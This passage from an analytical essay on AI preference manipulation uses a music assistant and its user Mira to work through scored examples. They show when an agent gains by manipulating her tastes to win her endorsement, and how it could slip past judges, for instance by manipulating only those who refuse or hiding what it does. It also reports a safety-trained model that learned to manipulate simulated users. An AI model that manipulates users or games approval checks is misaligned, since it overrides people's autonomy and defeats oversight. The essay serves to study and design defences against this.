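| Argue openly | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Manipulate | 23.2 | 16 | 8 |

In the last column, the agent values every remaining step at 1, so both methods waste time and it leaves her alone. Errors in the endorsement test also become less dangerous. The player might still admit a bad change that happened by accident, but it has no reason to search 200 campaigns for the one that the test wrongly passes.

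For the same reason, the player never teaches Mira anything. A designer can restore a reason to teach her by making her present evaluator assign value to the change itself. If the person in the ten-step example already wants the new preference, and the designer assigns a value of v to gaining it, open argument is worth 9 + v and manipulation 8 + v. The agent argues if v is greater than 1. Mira's lessons take two evenings, so her wish to love jazz would have to be worth more than 2. If manipulation were quicker than argument, the agent would manipulate her to grant her wish, and only a preference about the means would rule that out.

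Adding such a wish gives up part of the original guarantee, which assumed that the evaluator judges states of the world and not future evaluators. The player now has a limited control incentive over Mira's taste. It receives v for bringing about a change she already wants, but nothing for making her want a different one and nothing extra if she approves afterwards.

The guarantee also assumed that the evaluator does not directly affect the rest of the world, but a person's preferences do. If Mira grew so fond of the player that she stayed home on evenings she would otherwise spend with friends, the player would have more evenings to fill. Those evenings would score above zero even by her old tastes, so the player could gain by making her dependent on it.

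Training can also bring the problem back. Everitt and colleagues note that some common learning algorithms may naturally ignore future changes to the evaluator while others take them into account. A company might also compare many versions of the player and keep whichever scored best after its users' preferences had changed. The company would then be selecting for versions that happened to win endorsement, even though no version would plan to. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's gridworld experiment tested an agent that ignores future changes, but the experiment had no endorsement test and no person whose approval the agent could win.

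### Keeping the meta-preferences fixed

The player could get past the gate that relies on meta-preferences by first making Mira more open-minded, because each approved evaluator went on to judge the next change. A designer can prevent this by recording her meta-preferences at the start and using them throughout. The new evaluator then takes over only if

V(σₜ → θₜ₊₁, a; θ₁) > 0,

where θ₁ is Mira as she was when she first used the player. Her preferences can change, but the standard for approving changes stays the same. The two-stage plan was worth 27 points when the open-minded Mira could approve the jingles. Now it leaves nine evenings of pop, worth 9 in all, so the player gives the jazz lessons for 20.

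This remedy replaces one kind of lock-in with another, because it holds people to their old meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be fairly stable, but Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that they often change along with ordinary preferences. A man without children may want to be a person who puts his friends first. If he adopts a child, he may come to put the child first and be glad that he does. An assistant that relied on his old meta-preferences would treat his love for the child as a change to ignore. Pettigrew complains of the "dead hand of the past" in discussing a theory of rational choice that binds people to their early plans, and the complaint applies here too.

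Mira could renew the record once a year, but the player would then have a whole year to influence her answers. Everitt and colleagues suggest a design that could help, in which the agent learns its goal by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if that process will never change. The agent therefore has no reason to stop the user from replacing the process or to encourage it. If the player planned as if the yearly renewal would never happen, it would have no reason to prepare Mira for it. She would still have spent a year listening to what the player chose, so her new answers could reflect its influence even though it never tried to change them.

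### Judging how the change came about

Pettigrew describes a case of manipulation that would pass a test based on disclosure and later approval. He imagines that he is firmly against adopting a child and that his government pushes him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child so much that, when he learns about the methods, he is glad the government used them. If the problem is the methods, a test should examine them directly, whatever he thinks of the result.

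Philosophers call accounts of this kind historical, because they make a person's autonomy depend on how her desires developed. John Christman proposed one in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which amount to the following:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
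2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Mira's love of jazz passes the endorsement test because she followed it as it grew and welcomed it. Her taste for jingles fails if she would have resisted the campaign had she noticed it. Her later approval of the jingles doesn't change that result, so the player gains nothing by getting her to approve.

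Mele later offered a different condition, which *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) explains. A value is not a person's own if it arose in a way that bypassed her ability to control her mental life and, as a result, she is practically unable to get rid of it. Mele makes an exception if the person arranged the bypassing herself, which would cover the smoker who pays a hypnotist. He makes another if her other attitudes support the value and did not arise from such bypassing. But the condition does not exclude a manipulated taste that Mira could drop with some effort, so a player could instill tastes just weak enough to pass.

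A good history is not always enough, because a person can freely choose a desire and then lose control of it. In an example of Mele's, an addiction specialist deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience, then decides that the experiment is too dangerous but can't stop wanting the drug. Weimer adds a second addict who could stop if she decided to, but whose addiction keeps her from properly considering whether she should. He concludes that a person must be able both to recognise when she should give up a desire and to act on that judgement. Requiring that she be able to drop the desire at will would be too strict, since a devoted father can't choose to stop caring about his children, yet his devotion may still be his own. An endorsement test should therefore not count Mira's approval of jazz forever. If she later wants to be rid of the taste, or the player has made it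 hard for her to think about the matter, the player should check again.

Historical conditions can also exclude too much. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, discusses a paradox about acquiring new values. If they follow from a person's existing values, she is only working out who she already was, but if they don't, the change seems not to be her own doing. A test that admitted only tastes derived from Mira's existing ones would therefore exclude the most interesting kind of learning. Callard replies that a person's efforts can instead depend on the value she is trying to acquire. Mira's early lessons could then count as her own efforts because of the taste they are leading to, but a designer would struggle to confirm this until Mira had acquired it.

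The hardest objection to any test of endorsement is that manipulation may distort a person's judgement of her desires as much as the desires themselves. Checking that judgement with a further one leads back to Watson's regress, and *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two responses to it. Structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's, are based on how a person's desires fit together now, while procedural accounts, such as Christman's and Mele's, are based on how she came to have them.

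Christman argues that well-structured desires prove little, because brainwashing can leave someone with a perfectly coherent set of desires, and could even shape a whole life this way. But examining how the desires formed may not avoid the regress either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) also raises this doubt. Christman's conditions still depend on whether the person would have resisted, and someone manipulated since childhood might not resist anything.

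In later work, Christman moved to a hypothetical test of whether the person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on it at length, knowing its history. Weimer objects that her present state of mind determines her response, so the test has trouble distinguishing "psychological twins", two people with identical minds of whom one developed normally and the other was brainwashed. A reviewer of Christman's later book, *The Politics of Persons*, objects in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that requiring only hypothetical reflection is too weak. Both objections apply to the informed Mira whose verdict a player would have to predict.

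A designer can end the regress by relying on facts that don't depend on anyone's approval, such as whether a sponsor paid for the songs or whether the player invented a review. These facts are probably the most useful part of the historical approach, because a log can record them as they happen. But the designer must still decide which other methods inhibit reflection, and much of what Mira's endorsement was supposed to determine then depends on that decision.

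Excluding a preference change because of how it came about can also penalize the person whose preference changed instead of the system that changed it. The father in Pettigrew's case loves his child, and an assistant that ignored this would add to the harm. To avoid this, the designer can separate service from reward, so that the assistant could serve the father's current preference while the system that produced it gets no reward for producing it. An agent that accepts preference changes without planning on them comes close to this arrangement.

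### Consent in advance and delay

Asking Mira before a change begins prevents the player from using the change to win her approval. This works best if the designer fixes the date and wording of the question, so that the player cannot wait until she is in a good mood to ask. But if she has already been using the player for months, the player may have influenced her before she is asked.

Advance consent is most convincing when the later preference is temporary. Pettigrew describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that once he starts, he will want to stay for thirty, and that afterwards he will wish he had left after five. An app that logs him off after five minutes serves the preference he has both before and after. Adoption is different because the new preferences last, so it is less clear why the earlier self should bind the later one. Many philosophers think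 that removing someone's options reduces their autonomy. Pettigrew points out that binding therefore looks like a loss of autonomy if each successive self should be autonomous, but perhaps not if only the whole person needs to be.

Delaying when an endorsed change starts to count helps in a different way. Manipulation takes one step longer than open argument, and that extra step matters more when fewer steps remain in which to benefit. Suppose the agent in the ten-step example must wait six steps after winning endorsement, during which the old preference still scores it. Open argument is then worth 6 + 3 × 2 = 12, and manipulation 6 + 2 × 2.9 = 11.8. Over twenty steps, though, manipulation would lead again, by 40.8 to 32.

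These figures are based on the assumption that manipulated approval never fades. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, planted political opinions faded considerably within a week, so waiting could help detect some of them. But when Teng and colleagues' chatbots shifted people's moral views, the shifts showed no sign of fading after two weeks. She also needs a break from the agent during the wait, because it could otherwise use that time to maintain her approval.

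Asking more than once makes it less likely that someone passes the test by chance. If Mira is undecided and would agree on four evenings out of ten, the chance that she agrees on all three fixed dates is about 6 per cent, assuming her answers are independent. But the same rule would also reject about 27 per cent of people who are nearly sure and would agree on nine evenings out of ten.

### A judge the agent cannot influence

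Someone other than Mira could check how the player won her approval. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for organisations, recommends human review of AI outputs for manipulative effects in sensitive settings. It also recommends that organisations set criteria for separating legitimate influence from manipulation in each context, and monitor interactions against them. These measures are administrative and don't specify what the criteria should be.

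Even an imperfect judge can change what the agent does. In the ten-step example with no delay, if a judge recognises more than about 34 per cent of manipulated endorsements and cancels them, the agent does better by arguing openly than by manipulating people immediately. But the agent can also argue first and manipulate only the people who refuse. The judge must recognise about 85 per cent of cases to remove the advantage of doing this, because the agent gains so little from those people under their old preference. Deducting 10 points whenever the judge catches the agent lowers the required share to just under half, but also gives the agent more reason to hide what it does.

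The judge could be another AI, which would be cheap enough to run on every conversation. However, AI models tend to side with users. When Cheng and colleagues gave widely used models such as GPT-5 the conversations from their experiment, those models endorsed users nearly as often as the chatbot designed to be sycophantic. An AI judge with the same tendency might approve a change just because Mira said she was happy with it. It would be safer for the judge to check the player's methods and let Mira judge the taste herself.

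Another model could also conduct the interview about what she wants. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide people through reflection on their values before an AI learns a reward from their answers. If the interviewer gained nothing from her saying yes, the player would lose its control over the wording, but it would still have influenced her before the interview.

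Another hope is that the agent would refuse to manipulate people even if doing so increased its reward. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a statement of values for early training, under which AI should influence people only through evidence, demonstration and sound argument. The statement lists emotional manipulation and undisclosed nudging as violations. Such values might last if nothing later worked against them. But Williams and colleagues started with a safety-trained model, and it still learned to manipulate simulated users once it was rewarded for their approval.

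### Limiting the whole course of influence

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas in a framework called Constructive Alignment. In it, an AI tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, but may use only policies that satisfy five constraints. The jingle campaign shows how each constraint could fail if it were the only one.

| Constraint | What it requires | How the jingle campaign could pass |
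|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values | Mira's values shift along with her taste |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret by the preferences she has at the end | She ends up loving jingles |
| Bounded influence | Limited distance from how she would have developed under a baseline policy | The player moves her slowly and not too far |
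| Epistemic integrity | No increase in factual errors that shape her preferences | The campaign tells her nothing false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Her future options stay open when her preferences are unclear | She can still choose other music |

The endorsement constraint is the weakest against manipulation because it relies on the final self. Kanwal and Tran chose this version for simplicity and mention that one could require endorsement over a longer period instead. The coherence constraint has the fault Christman found in structural accounts of autonomy, since thorough manipulation can produce a very coherent person. The ban on spreading factual errors would stop the invented reviews but not the jingles.

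That leaves the limit on influence to do most of the work. Let θₜ be the person's preferences at step t. The constraint measures

Δₜ = d(average θₜ under the AI's policy, average θₜ under the baseline),

where d is some measure of distance. No single Δₜ may exceed one limit, and their sum may not exceed another. The baseline need not be inaction. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. This would help Mira, because a good teacher would also have brought her to love jazz, and the player's lessons would use up little of the allowance. But someone has to decide that the player is teaching her and not advertising to her.

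The formula also compares averages, which creates a loophole like the one in the chess example. If the player's campaign were equally likely to raise or lower Mira's liking for jazz by the same amount, the two shifts would cancel and Δₜ would be zero. A designer could instead measure the distance for each possible outcome before averaging, but ordinary unpredictability in her tastes would then use up some of the allowance too.

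Another part of the framework is more directly relevant to manufactured consent. Kanwal and Tran separate the AI's actions from the structure of the interaction, which covers how it presents options and asks for people's views. Designers and institutions, rather than the AI's learned policy, control that structure. The player could then choose the music but not when or how anyone asks Mira about it. Kanwal and Tran give a mathematical sketch without experiments, and leave open the limits, the distance measure and the baseline.
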